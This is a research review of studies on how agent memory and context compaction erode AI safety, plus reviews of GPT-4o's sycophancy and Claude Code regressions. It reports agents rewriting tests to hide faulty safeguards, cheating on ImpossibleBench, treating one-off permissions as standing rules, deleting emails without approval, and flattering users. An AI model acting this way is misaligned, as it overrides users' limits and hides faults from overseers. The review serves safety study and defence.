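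Such a memory contains nothing malicious for a filter to detect, because the user did ask the agent not to check and the agent wrote the note itself. Attackers can also plant harmful instructions in an assistant's memory, but a filter can look for those.

Checking the scope of each note would find more. Liang and colleagues had a judge model compare 599 notes with the instructions behind them on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. The judge rated 93% of the notes broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average. But these ratings didn't reliably predict which notes would cause harm, so deleting only the broadest notes would have left most of the risk in place. Notes on the three narrowest levels led to unsafe actions 79.1% of the time, compared with 86.0% for notes on the broadest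 level.

Only 15% of GPT-5.6's permission notes stated a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% of those from the Claude models. GPT-5.6's notes still increased its unsafe actions in all four groups of tasks, which is another reason to test what an agent does with its notes as well as reading them.

### Flattery, harsh criticism and hidden defects

Memory can also distort an agent's judgement of a user's work. In some sessions, users described a painful event and asked for kindness. In others, they described a setback caused by lenient feedback and asked for rigour. Each model wrote ten notes from each kind of session, then reviewed unrelated mathematics, arguments and poems.

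After the requests for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one in 55% of pairs, up from 21%, and missed 29.3% of mathematical errors, up from 22.0%. After the requests for rigour, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. All five Claude models made this mistake far more often with the notes, although the test had only 40 sound arguments. Since the two kinds of note pushed judgements in opposite directions, their content must matter, not just the presence of extra text. OpenAI has also said that memory sometimes made flattery worse in a released model.

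The third group of experiments involved software tests. In each of ten sessions, an agent found a failing test for a small program. The program was correct and locked against editing, but the test was out of date, so the right fix was to update it. The agent kept a note of what it learned. It then faced 50 cases in which the failing test was correct and the locked program was a faulty safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. It should have left the test alone and reported the fault.

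Agents with notes often changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault. Opus 4.7, for example, recognised the faulty permission check as a security problem but rewrote the test to expect that an unknown user could delete things. Anyone who later repaired the check would have seen the test fail.

The researchers also used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating.

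| Model | Faults hidden, no memory | Faults hidden, transcript | Faults hidden, note | Cheating on ImpossibleBench with a note, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 44.7% | 78.0% | +4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% | +16 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 9.0% | 76.8% | +19 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% | +45 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% | +1 |

Opus 4.8's cheating rate on ImpossibleBench rose from 29% to 74%, even though the system prompt forbade changing the tests. In one run, it first wrote that its notes concerned a different kind of project and left the tests alone. After a failed submission, it decided that the task did match its notes and edited the test. In another run, Sonnet 5 dismissed the ban on editing tests as boilerplate. The newer Sonnet and Opus models had resisted the permission notes better than their predecessors, but their cheating on ImpossibleBench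 increased more.

Fable 5 cheated in 18% of runs without notes and 19% with them, but runs that reached the 300-message limit counted as honest. Among finished runs, cheating rose from 22% without notes to 34% with them, so notes may affect Fable more than the main result suggests. Notes also changed how many runs it finished, which makes the second comparison less reliable.

More harmless sessions didn't always lead to more hidden faults. Opus 4.8 hid 8% of the faults after five sessions, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. The researchers used only six notes for each number of sessions, so one or two unusual notes could have changed these figures considerably.

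### What happens as memory grows

Assistants that work for months accumulate far more than one note. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, tested whether this accumulation makes them less safe. A growing count of violations would not be enough to show that memory was the cause. When the researchers ran an email assistant on an old mailbox from the energy company Enron, violations accumulated even without memory, as the company neared collapse and the emails became more numerous and sensitive.

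The researchers therefore froze the memory at regular points and gave the assistant the same 40 requests each time, without saving those requests to memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the assistant was unsafe with memory, safe without it, and had taken the unsafe content from memory. In a simulated clinic, for example, an assistant might answer one diabetic patient's question with details from another patient's records.

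The researchers tested eight memory designs in the clinic, in a simulated university office and on the Enron emails. Violations generally increased as memory grew. In the two simulations, the violation rate reached roughly 30% to 50% for designs that searched widely through old material. For a design that favoured recent messages, it stayed fairly flat, often between 10% and 20%. These rates are high partly because the researchers used requests that at least one design had failed in a pilot. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates. The trend remained when the earlier sessions were shuffled, so the content of the memory mattered more than its order.

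Memory designs that relied on summaries tended to have more violations. In one case, an assistant summarised two emails about severance pay, £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another, as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000, which neither email mentioned.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work directly on a user's computer. The agent's memory contained its own note about a routine task that would expose passwords or other credentials if followed. The researchers surrounded this unchanged note with up to 20,000 tokens of ordinary conversations with developers. Violations increased in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 10% (2 of 20 test tasks) on OpenClaw but reached 30% (6 of 20) on SecLaw.

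The researchers suggest two mechanisms. In *attention dilution*, safety instructions have less influence as the surrounding text grows. In *context normalisation*, repeated routine talk about configurations and services makes handling credentials seem ordinary. The experiment can't separate the two because the added conversation also contained more of this routine talk. Adding the same amount of conversation about an unrelated topic, such as gardening, would help to tell them apart.

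Other evidence suggests that the subject of memories can matter more than their number. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports an experiment that added harmless memories on one theme, such as money worries. Models became more willing to help with harmful requests mainly when the request matched the theme. This fits the office results, since a larger memory is more likely to contain something that matches a request, but it explains the rise on OpenClaw and SecLaw less well.

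In one test by Liang and colleagues, adding to the model's memory made it safer. When they put a long, harmless profile of the user into Sonnet 4.6's memory before the chore, the model wrote fewer standing rules, and its rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%.

### Memories that are already misleading

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, skipped the question of how bad memories form and planted them among correct ones. They used three patterns:

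- **Overgeneralised experience:** a record of success without its conditions, such as a note that a medicine relieved a headache but not who should avoid it.
- **Fragmented correct information:** true facts scattered across entries without a clear warning, so that the model has to combine them to see the danger.
- **Consensus bias:** several entries that repeat the same bad advice, which the model may mistake for reliable agreement.

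In one of the resulting errors, which they call the persistent consent fallacy, an agent remembers that a user once agreed to share some data and treats this as lasting permission. This closely resembles Liang and colleagues' permission notes.

On questions about subjects such as health and finance, misleading memories raised the share of unsafe answers from 27.3% to 67.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 50.5% to 85.2% for Qwen3-32B. But on tasks with tools, Qwen3-32B was unsafe 78.3% of the time without memory and 77.1% with it, so memory doesn't explain its failures there. Xie and colleagues also simulated users who praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution. By the third round, the average unsafe rate across nine models was 88% with this feedback and 80% without it. These figures don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers also worded the questions persuasively. By late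 2026, the models were old too.

### How closely the tests resemble products

Liang and colleagues loaded a note automatically, which is realistic for at least one product. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code writes notes based on the user's corrections and preferences, keeps them separate for each code repository, and loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes at the start of every conversation. A note from a chore in one repository therefore shouldn't affect work in another, let alone a household task.

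ChatGPT's memory is less confined. OpenAI's help pages describe saved memories, some of which ChatGPT chooses itself, and a separate setting that lets it refer to past chats. Deleting a chat doesn't automatically delete a memory saved from it. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's figures for its 2026 update, including a rise in preference adherence from 55.3% to 71.3%. A higher score means ChatGPT follows users' preferences more often, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT ignores them when they don't apply.

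Many products search a large store of memories and load only those that seem relevant. This could keep a note about deleting files out of a payment task, but it could also load a more harmful memory. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) warns that searching by similar meaning can retrieve memories from unrelated parts of a user's life. For example, a remark about being impatient might lead an agent to weaken a professional tool's safety settings.

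The experiments also differ from ordinary use because Liang and colleagues scripted the chores, simulated the high-stakes actions, and chose later tasks outside the scope of each memory. Five of their six models were Claude models. The experiments provide strong evidence that memory can cause these failures in the models tested, but a rate of 80% in such scenarios is a poor guide to how often users would encounter them.

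### Remedies and their costs

Liang and colleagues suggest training models to record the scope of each permission and having the software ask the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action. They tested neither suggestion, but other researchers have tried remedies for related problems.

Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested a pair of models. The first kept a record of who was allowed to do what as permissions changed, and the second used only that record to decide whether to carry out requests. The second model carried out 0.8% of unauthorised requests when the first wrote a structured record from the full history at once, and 27.7% when the first updated its record step by step. When a record wrongly showed a request as authorised, the second model carried it out in 99.0% of trials. After the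 record was corrected, it did so in 1 of 390 trials.

Their remedies reduced the errors, but two of them also blocked much legitimate work. The starting figures below differ because the comparisons average the results differently.

| Remedy | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only entries whose sources could grant permission | 23.5% → 7.3% | 93.1% → 53.2% |
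| Log each change and let ordinary code work out the current permissions | 23.4% → 9.3% | 93.0% → 68.6% |
| Tell the model to record only permissions that an authorised person granted | 27.7% → 13.5% | 94.5% → 92.2% |
| Rebuild the record from the full history after every three updates | 27.7% → 4.3% | 94.5% → 96.0% |

The instruction worked in procurement and finance but backfired in cybersecurity, where unauthorised actions rose from 10.5% to 20.4%. There, the model wrote more malformed updates, which the software rejected, leaving outdated permissions in force. Rebuilding gave the best results, but the model had to read up to three times as much text, and the benefit could disappear quickly. In one test, the rate was 2.5% just after a rebuild and 48.1% after two more updates. Even an accurate record wouldn't stop an agent from reading too much into it, as agents did with Liang and colleagues'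 transcripts.

Correcting a memory in conversation seems to do little. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that save a user's doubtful claims and rely on them in later chats. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it. The researchers tried several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. On one platform, without a remedy, the model relied on the claim in 36.3% of later chats on the same subject. This fell to 33.6% when the user took the claim back, 30.3% when the user asked the agent to correct its note, and 27.8% when the user told it to treat all notes as unverified. The researchers didn't measure how much these remedies reduced useful personalisation.

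Xie and colleagues found that a safety reminder in the system prompt reduced unsafe answers to questions from 76.2% to 55.5% in the first round, but hardly helped in tasks with tools. Letting models correct their memories worked better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe answers to questions fell from 67% to 19%. The model could also search the web in that test, which may account for some of the drop.

Developers can also check retrieved memories before the model uses them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines these memories together with the request. It caught 97% and 98% of the violations in their two office simulations, but roughly half of its warnings were false alarms, judging by its F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.57.

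A safeguard outside the model doesn't depend on how the model reads its notes. Anthropic's documentation describes Claude Code's notes as context, not enforced settings, and recommends a *hook*, a program that runs before a tool call, to block an action regardless of what the model decides. The developer has to anticipate which actions to block, though. Software could also let permissions expire. However, *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agent memory, found almost no mechanisms for expiring permissions, revoking them during use, or checking whether they were still current when the agent acted on them.

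## Do safety instructions survive when an agent summarises its own context?

Safety instructions are often lost when an agent summarises its own context. Summaries tend to record the work but omit the rules for doing it, though how much is lost varies greatly with the model that writes the summary. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, posted an account of the best-known case in February 2026.

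Yue had tried an OpenClaw agent on a small test inbox, where it suggested deletions and waited for her approval. She then pointed it at her real inbox and told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails. She wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2026) that the real inbox's size triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. According to Fortune (2026), she called the episode a "rookie mistake".

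Her screenshots support part of this account, showing the agent running commands to trash old mail while she writes "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW". But TechCrunch could not independently verify what happened to the inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them and relies on a single news report. Soon afterwards, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that recognises more stop phrases, including "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" and "do not do that". This change concerns the ignored stop messages, so it doesn't confirm Yue's explanation that compaction caused the deletions.

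*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether an agent can lose a safety instruction when it compacts, or summarises, its context. The researchers gave an agent a simulated inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not act until told to. The agent ran on the open model gpt-oss-120b and used OpenClaw's summary prompt. It deleted nothing before compaction. The researchers then continued each of 20 compacted sessions five times with a message such as "Keep going", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 continuations.

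The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 continuations where the summary had dropped the instruction and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it. Restating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the total from 30 to 13. Yue's explanation is therefore plausible, but a lost instruction doesn't account for every deletion. In one of the remaining 13 cases, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

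### Why summaries lose rules

Compaction typically starts when the context window is 90% to 95% full (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*). The software has a model summarise the older part of the session, then replaces that part with the summary. In OpenClaw, the agent continues from the summary and the most recent messages (OpenClaw, *Context Window & Compaction*). Some other products replace the whole history. At the next compaction, the model summarises the old summary along with the newer messages, so a rule left out of the first summary usually can't return unless someone repeats it.

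Very little text survives. In tests by Wang and colleagues, language models reduced histories of about 100,000 tokens to between 350 and 860 tokens.

Whether safety instructions survive depends partly on what the model is told to include in the summary. In its standard summary prompt, Anthropic asks for whatever would help the model continue the task, such as its current state and next steps. An agent sorting an inbox needs a record of which emails it has covered, but it can continue without the instruction to wait for approval. Progress also tends to appear many times in the history, and often in files the agent can reread, while a user may state a rule only once.

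Rewording can also damage a rule. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes lost rules from rules that survive in a weaker form. For example, "delete nothing until I confirm" might become "the user wants to review deletions", which would allow the review to happen after the deletion. Someone who only checked whether the summary mentioned deletions would miss the change.

### From a lost rule to a forbidden action

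*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. Each of nine simulated office tasks began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of ordinary work, the agent received a request that would break the rule. Code checked whether the agent's tool call broke it, for example by including an outside email address. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent broke the rule. Each figure for a single model is based on 27 runs.

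| Model | No rule given | Rule in full history | Rule given, then compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

DeepSeek and Kimi broke rules more often after compaction than when they had never received a rule, but 27 runs are too few to rule out chance.

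Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules that a company might add for its own reasons, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email. The increase was only 6 points for rules against things that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. A summary can't delete a refusal learned in training, because the refusal doesn't depend on the context window, but Yue's instruction to wait had no trained refusal behind it.

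To check that the missing rule caused the violations, Chen had three judge models vote on whether the summaries from 81 compacted runs still contained the rule. Agents broke it in none of the 18 runs whose summaries kept it and in 40% of the 63 whose summaries did not. Chen also edited summaries for GLM-5.1, which broke the rules in 60% of runs when the summary left them out and in none when Chen put them back.

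A model that follows rules well can still break them when another model writes its summaries. GLM broke no rules in the main test, where it wrote its own summaries. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke rules in 53% of the runs that tested the company rules. The agent matters too, because with DeepSeek's summaries Claude broke the rules in 33% of runs and DeepSeek in 93%. Chen therefore goes too far in concluding that the summariser causes the failure and the agent does not. A developer who switches to a cheaper summariser should retest the agent's safety, even if nothing else has changed.

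The 30% average probably overstates the effect of one compaction in a product with longer summaries, because Chen set a tight word limit. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7% to 28%. But agents compact their context repeatedly in long sessions, and in a separate test violations reached 78% after four rounds.

### How much do coding sessions lose?

Chen wrote both the rules and the requests that would break them. For a more natural test, Wang and colleagues collected 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, which are requests to fix or change software. They paired each constraint with a record of about 100,000 tokens from a coding agent working on that issue, then compacted the record in six ways. The four methods that used a language model kept between 21.4% and 28.6% of the constraints, and no method kept more.

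The researchers then gave a model each compacted record and a question with two possible answers, one of which followed the constraint. With the language-model summaries, the model chose that answer 83% to 86% of the time, compared with 93% to 94% when the researchers restated the constraint. Losing a constraint therefore often made no difference to the answer, perhaps because the work already done led to the same answer.

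Wang and colleagues also inserted their own constraints into other long histories, and on average only 17% survived. The average would be about 23% without two methods that don't use a language model to write a summary and kept almost nothing. The results for GPT-5.4-mini ranged from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the prompt and the type of session. The lowest figure came from chat histories that the researchers had assembled from many separate conversations, where a summariser could easily treat an early instruction as out of date.

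Constraints given later were also more likely to survive. In sessions with tools, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. Users often give their rules at the start, where this setup kept the smallest share.

Salle and colleagues studied much longer tasks with stronger models. In one of their benchmarks, ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The first message contains three rules against cheating, which forbid copying the original, using the internet, and submitting anything that isn't original work. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth.

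| Model | Rules missing per summary, of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Some of the rise over successive compactions probably comes from a change in the mix of models. At the lowest compaction threshold, the two GPT models averaged 15 and 28 compactions per run across the benchmarks, compared with about 5 for Opus 4.6. The later averages therefore come mostly from the models that lose more rules.

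Compacting at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 made little difference to the task scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on any of the three benchmarks where the scores were precise enough to judge. On one of these benchmarks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. The agents could recover most of what they needed by rereading their files, but the rules against cheating existed only in the context window. A developer who watched only the scores would usually not notice that the rules were gone.

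Real users' sessions lost fewer instructions. Salle and colleagues examined 44 sessions between people and coding agents and found 269 constraints that still applied when the agent summarised its context. The summaries kept 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second judge model. They lost 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

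The 81% here and the 28.6% in Wang and colleagues' test come from different summarisers and different kinds of session. The 81% is probably closer to what users of commercial coding agents experience, since those summaries came from Claude Code in actual use, while Wang and colleagues used smaller open models.

In realistic work, it is also less clear that lost rules lead to violations. In ProgramBench, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it. In the users' sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). Both differences could be due to chance. When Opus 4.6 broke a ProgramBench rule, it usually did so before its first compaction, so compaction can't have caused those violations.

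These results are compatible with Chen's, because every session in Chen's test ended with a request to do the forbidden thing, whereas ordinary work may never call for it. The danger is greatest when the next step of the task is what the rule forbids, as it was in Yue's inbox.

### Rules that remain but lose their influence

An agent can also fail to follow a rule that is still in its context window. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight formatting rules at the start of a simulated debugging session. Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included a required incident number. Gemma 4 31B followed the ban throughout. The amount of text in the context predicted failures, and adding the number of turns barely improved the prediction. Gamage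 did not test whether compliance with safety-related prohibitions falls at the same rate.

When an agent breaks a rule after summarising its context, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether the summary dropped the rule or the agent ignored it. A tester can find out by running the same request with the full history, with the summary alone, and with the summary plus the rule. Wang and colleagues did this with six constraints, letting the model write its own reply or tool call.

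| What the model read | Replies that followed the constraint |
|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 27.8% |
| Full history with the constraint | 73.4% |
| Summary of that history | 31.8% |
| Summary with the constraint added at the end | 99.7% |

Neglect of the constraint accounts for the gap between 73.4% and 99.7% compliance, although placing the constraint just before the request also raised the second figure. Compaction reduced compliance to 31.8%, almost as low as if the user had never stated the constraint. A short summary with the rule attached led to higher compliance than the full history, so a developer who preserves the rules separately could make an agent more obedient by compacting its context.

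### Keeping rules out of the summary

Asking the summariser to preserve rules isn't enough. OpenClaw's prompt has a section for constraints, and the prompt Salle and colleagues used also asks for them. When Wang and colleagues added a more explicit request to Anthropic's prompt and tested it on the stitched chat histories, the share of constraints kept rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.

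Their better remedy, *constraint extraction*, keeps the rules in a separate list. After each user message, a small model checks whether the user has given an instruction meant to last beyond the current request and, if so, adds it to the list. The software attaches this list to the summary after every compaction.

| Type of session | Kept by the summary | Kept by the list | Compliance, summary alone | Compliance, summary and list |
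|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

The compliance figures come from questions with two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Reading the user's messages took at most about 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history.

These results cover the constraints the researchers inserted, not the 126 natural ones, which may be harder to recognise. The extractor reads only what the user writes, so it would miss a company policy the agent found in a document. It also adds rules without removing old ones. If Yue had later approved the deletions, her instruction to wait would still have been on the list. An extractor could record a one-off permission as a lasting one, the same error that made agents' own notes harmful in later sessions.

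Chen instead re-inserted the exact text of each rule after every compaction. Violations fell to zero in all seven models, and the added text used about 47 tokens. Agents also completed 99% of similar but permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the full history. This works only for rules that someone can identify and quote, and it doesn't fully protect against a person who pretends to have the authority to cancel them.

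*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) tests Claude Code's summary prompt on 20 sets of instructions from real projects. With Sonnet 4.6, 53% of the safety rules survived one compaction and 10% survived five. The paper also proposes a method that uses a classifier to sort each line by type, keeps rules word for word while shortening the rest, and marks the result as unsafe if a rule is missing. This method preserved 96% of the rules over five rounds, but it doesn't protect a rule that the classifier mistakes for ordinary information.

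Claude Code itself loses fewer written rules than that test might suggest, because it reloads much of its starting material after compaction. Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in the project's main instruction file, since compaction summarises away rules that load only with particular files or folders. OpenClaw can re-insert chosen sections of its instruction file, such as "Red Lines", according to its *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable*. Neither arrangement protects an instruction that a user types during a conversation, as Yue did, unless someone saves it to the instruction file.

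An agent may break a rule even when the rule is still in its context. This happened in 13 of the 100 inbox continuations where the agent had just reread the rule. Actions that are hard to undo therefore need a block outside the model, such as the hooks that Anthropic recommends for Claude Code. Blocks work better for rules about a particular command, such as deleting email, than for instructions about how to work, such as finishing one part before starting the next.

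## Why did developers' own tests miss interactions in released products?

Developers' tests missed these interactions because they didn't measure the behaviour that changed, or because they ran under conditions that differed from real use. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a review of such a failure. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, and three changes by Anthropic made its programming agent, Claude Code, perform worse. Outside testers face a similar problem, as a dispute over answers about elections showed in late 2026.

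### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, early use had shown that the model was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

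The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI suspected that together they had made the model sycophantic.

OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals during reinforcement learning, and it added a new one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from ChatGPT users. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

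A signal can lose influence without changing. In a hypothetical example, a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The main signal gives the frank answer 8 points and the flattering one 5. User feedback adds 1 point to the frank answer and 3 to the flattering one, and some other change adds the same amounts. With either addition alone, the frank answer still wins 9 to 8, but with both, the flattering answer wins 11 to 10.

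| What training rewards | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 8 | 5 |
| Main signal and user feedback | 9 | 8 |
| Main signal and the other change | 9 | 8 |
| All three | 10 | 11 |

The main signal gives the frank answer a 3-point lead in every row. Either addition alone leaves that answer ahead, but the two together put it behind. A tester who checked each addition separately and looked only at which answer won would approve both.

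It is less certain that a combination of changes made GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so a change that "looked beneficial" alone might already have made the model more sycophantic without anyone noticing. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention a combination. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to train versions with only some of the changes and measure sycophancy in each.

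Memory's role is also unclear. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it does so broadly. In later experiments with Claude models, a user's past request for kindness distorted reviews of unrelated work. This shows that such an effect is possible, but not how much it mattered here.

OpenAI did test the combined model before release, in several ways.

| Test | What it measured | Why it didn't stop the release |
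|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | A sycophantic model can harm users who mean no harm |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it felt slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check |
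| A/B test, which gives some users the new version | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | The users who tried it seemed to like it |

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a model learns in training to get approval by agreeing with people, its ratings should rise.

The expert testers provided the only warning, though some were more concerned about a change in tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether their impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

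OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Some of the company's researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints about Claude Code to three changes that lowered its quality. The changes did not cause a safety failure, but they matter here because they passed the kinds of tests that developers also use to check safeguards.

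| Change | Released | Undone or fixed | Result of testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | Passed code reviews and automated tests |
| Length limit added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | No loss found in several weeks of testing |

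The first change was a deliberate trade-off that users disliked, so the tests had not missed an interaction. But it made the other problems harder to recognise. The three changes affected different users at different times, which made the complaints look like a broad and inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic had trouble telling the complaints apart from normal variation in feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems.

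The second change introduced a fault in how Claude Code handled the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation history so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers keep a temporary copy of recently processed text, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. After an idle hour the copy is gone, and the servers have to process the whole history again. Anthropic wanted to make the first request after that cheaper by leaving out old reasoning, then go back to sending everything.

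Instead, Claude Code had the servers discard all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, that counted as a new turn, so the agent lost even the reasoning behind its current work. It kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The missing reasoning also prevented the servers from reusing their cached copies, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

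Claude Code managed the history, Anthropic's programming interface (API) removed reasoning on request, and the model relied on the reasoning that remained. Unlike in the telephone examples, one part was faulty, because Claude Code repeated a request that it should have made once. But the API did what Claude Code requested and the model worked with the history it received, so a test of either one alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

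To trigger the fault, a tester had to leave a session idle for more than an hour and then continue it for several turns. Even then, an unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning interacted with the clearing of old reasoning and suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Anthropic's staff therefore missed it even when they tested the version that customers used. An internal experiment with message queuing also made the fault harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

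The length limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because the new Opus 4.7 tended to write too much. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit.

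According to Anthropic, the limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. The 3% figure doesn't show how much of the harm depended on that combination. To find out, Anthropic would also need to test the limit without the other changes. The figure also comes from a single evaluation, so the effect on ordinary programming may have been larger or smaller.

Outside evidence supports the general account. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files. The audit found that Claude had shifted towards editing before researching a problem and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ also mentions a report, from only one user, that the length instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

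The same kind of failure in a safeguard might take longer to find. Programmers notice and complain when an agent they use every day starts losing earlier context. A weakened refusal shows only when someone makes a harmful request, and people who get what they asked for have little reason to report it. Clearing the agent's reasoning could also affect safety directly if it removed a warning that the agent needed later.

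### The disputed election answers

In the cases above, the developers tested their own products. Outsiders often test a model through its API, which may lack safeguards the company built into its app. This became a point of dispute before the November 2026 US midterm elections.

Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, commissioned a study that put common voter questions to seven AI products. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote in an October sample were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. The products refused, returned an error or gave no answer for 32% of voting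 questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

NPR reported on the study on 2 November, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the testers did part of their research through an API. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's API responses against its web responses and found them comparable. The check was internal, so outsiders can't judge how many questions it covered or what counted as comparable.

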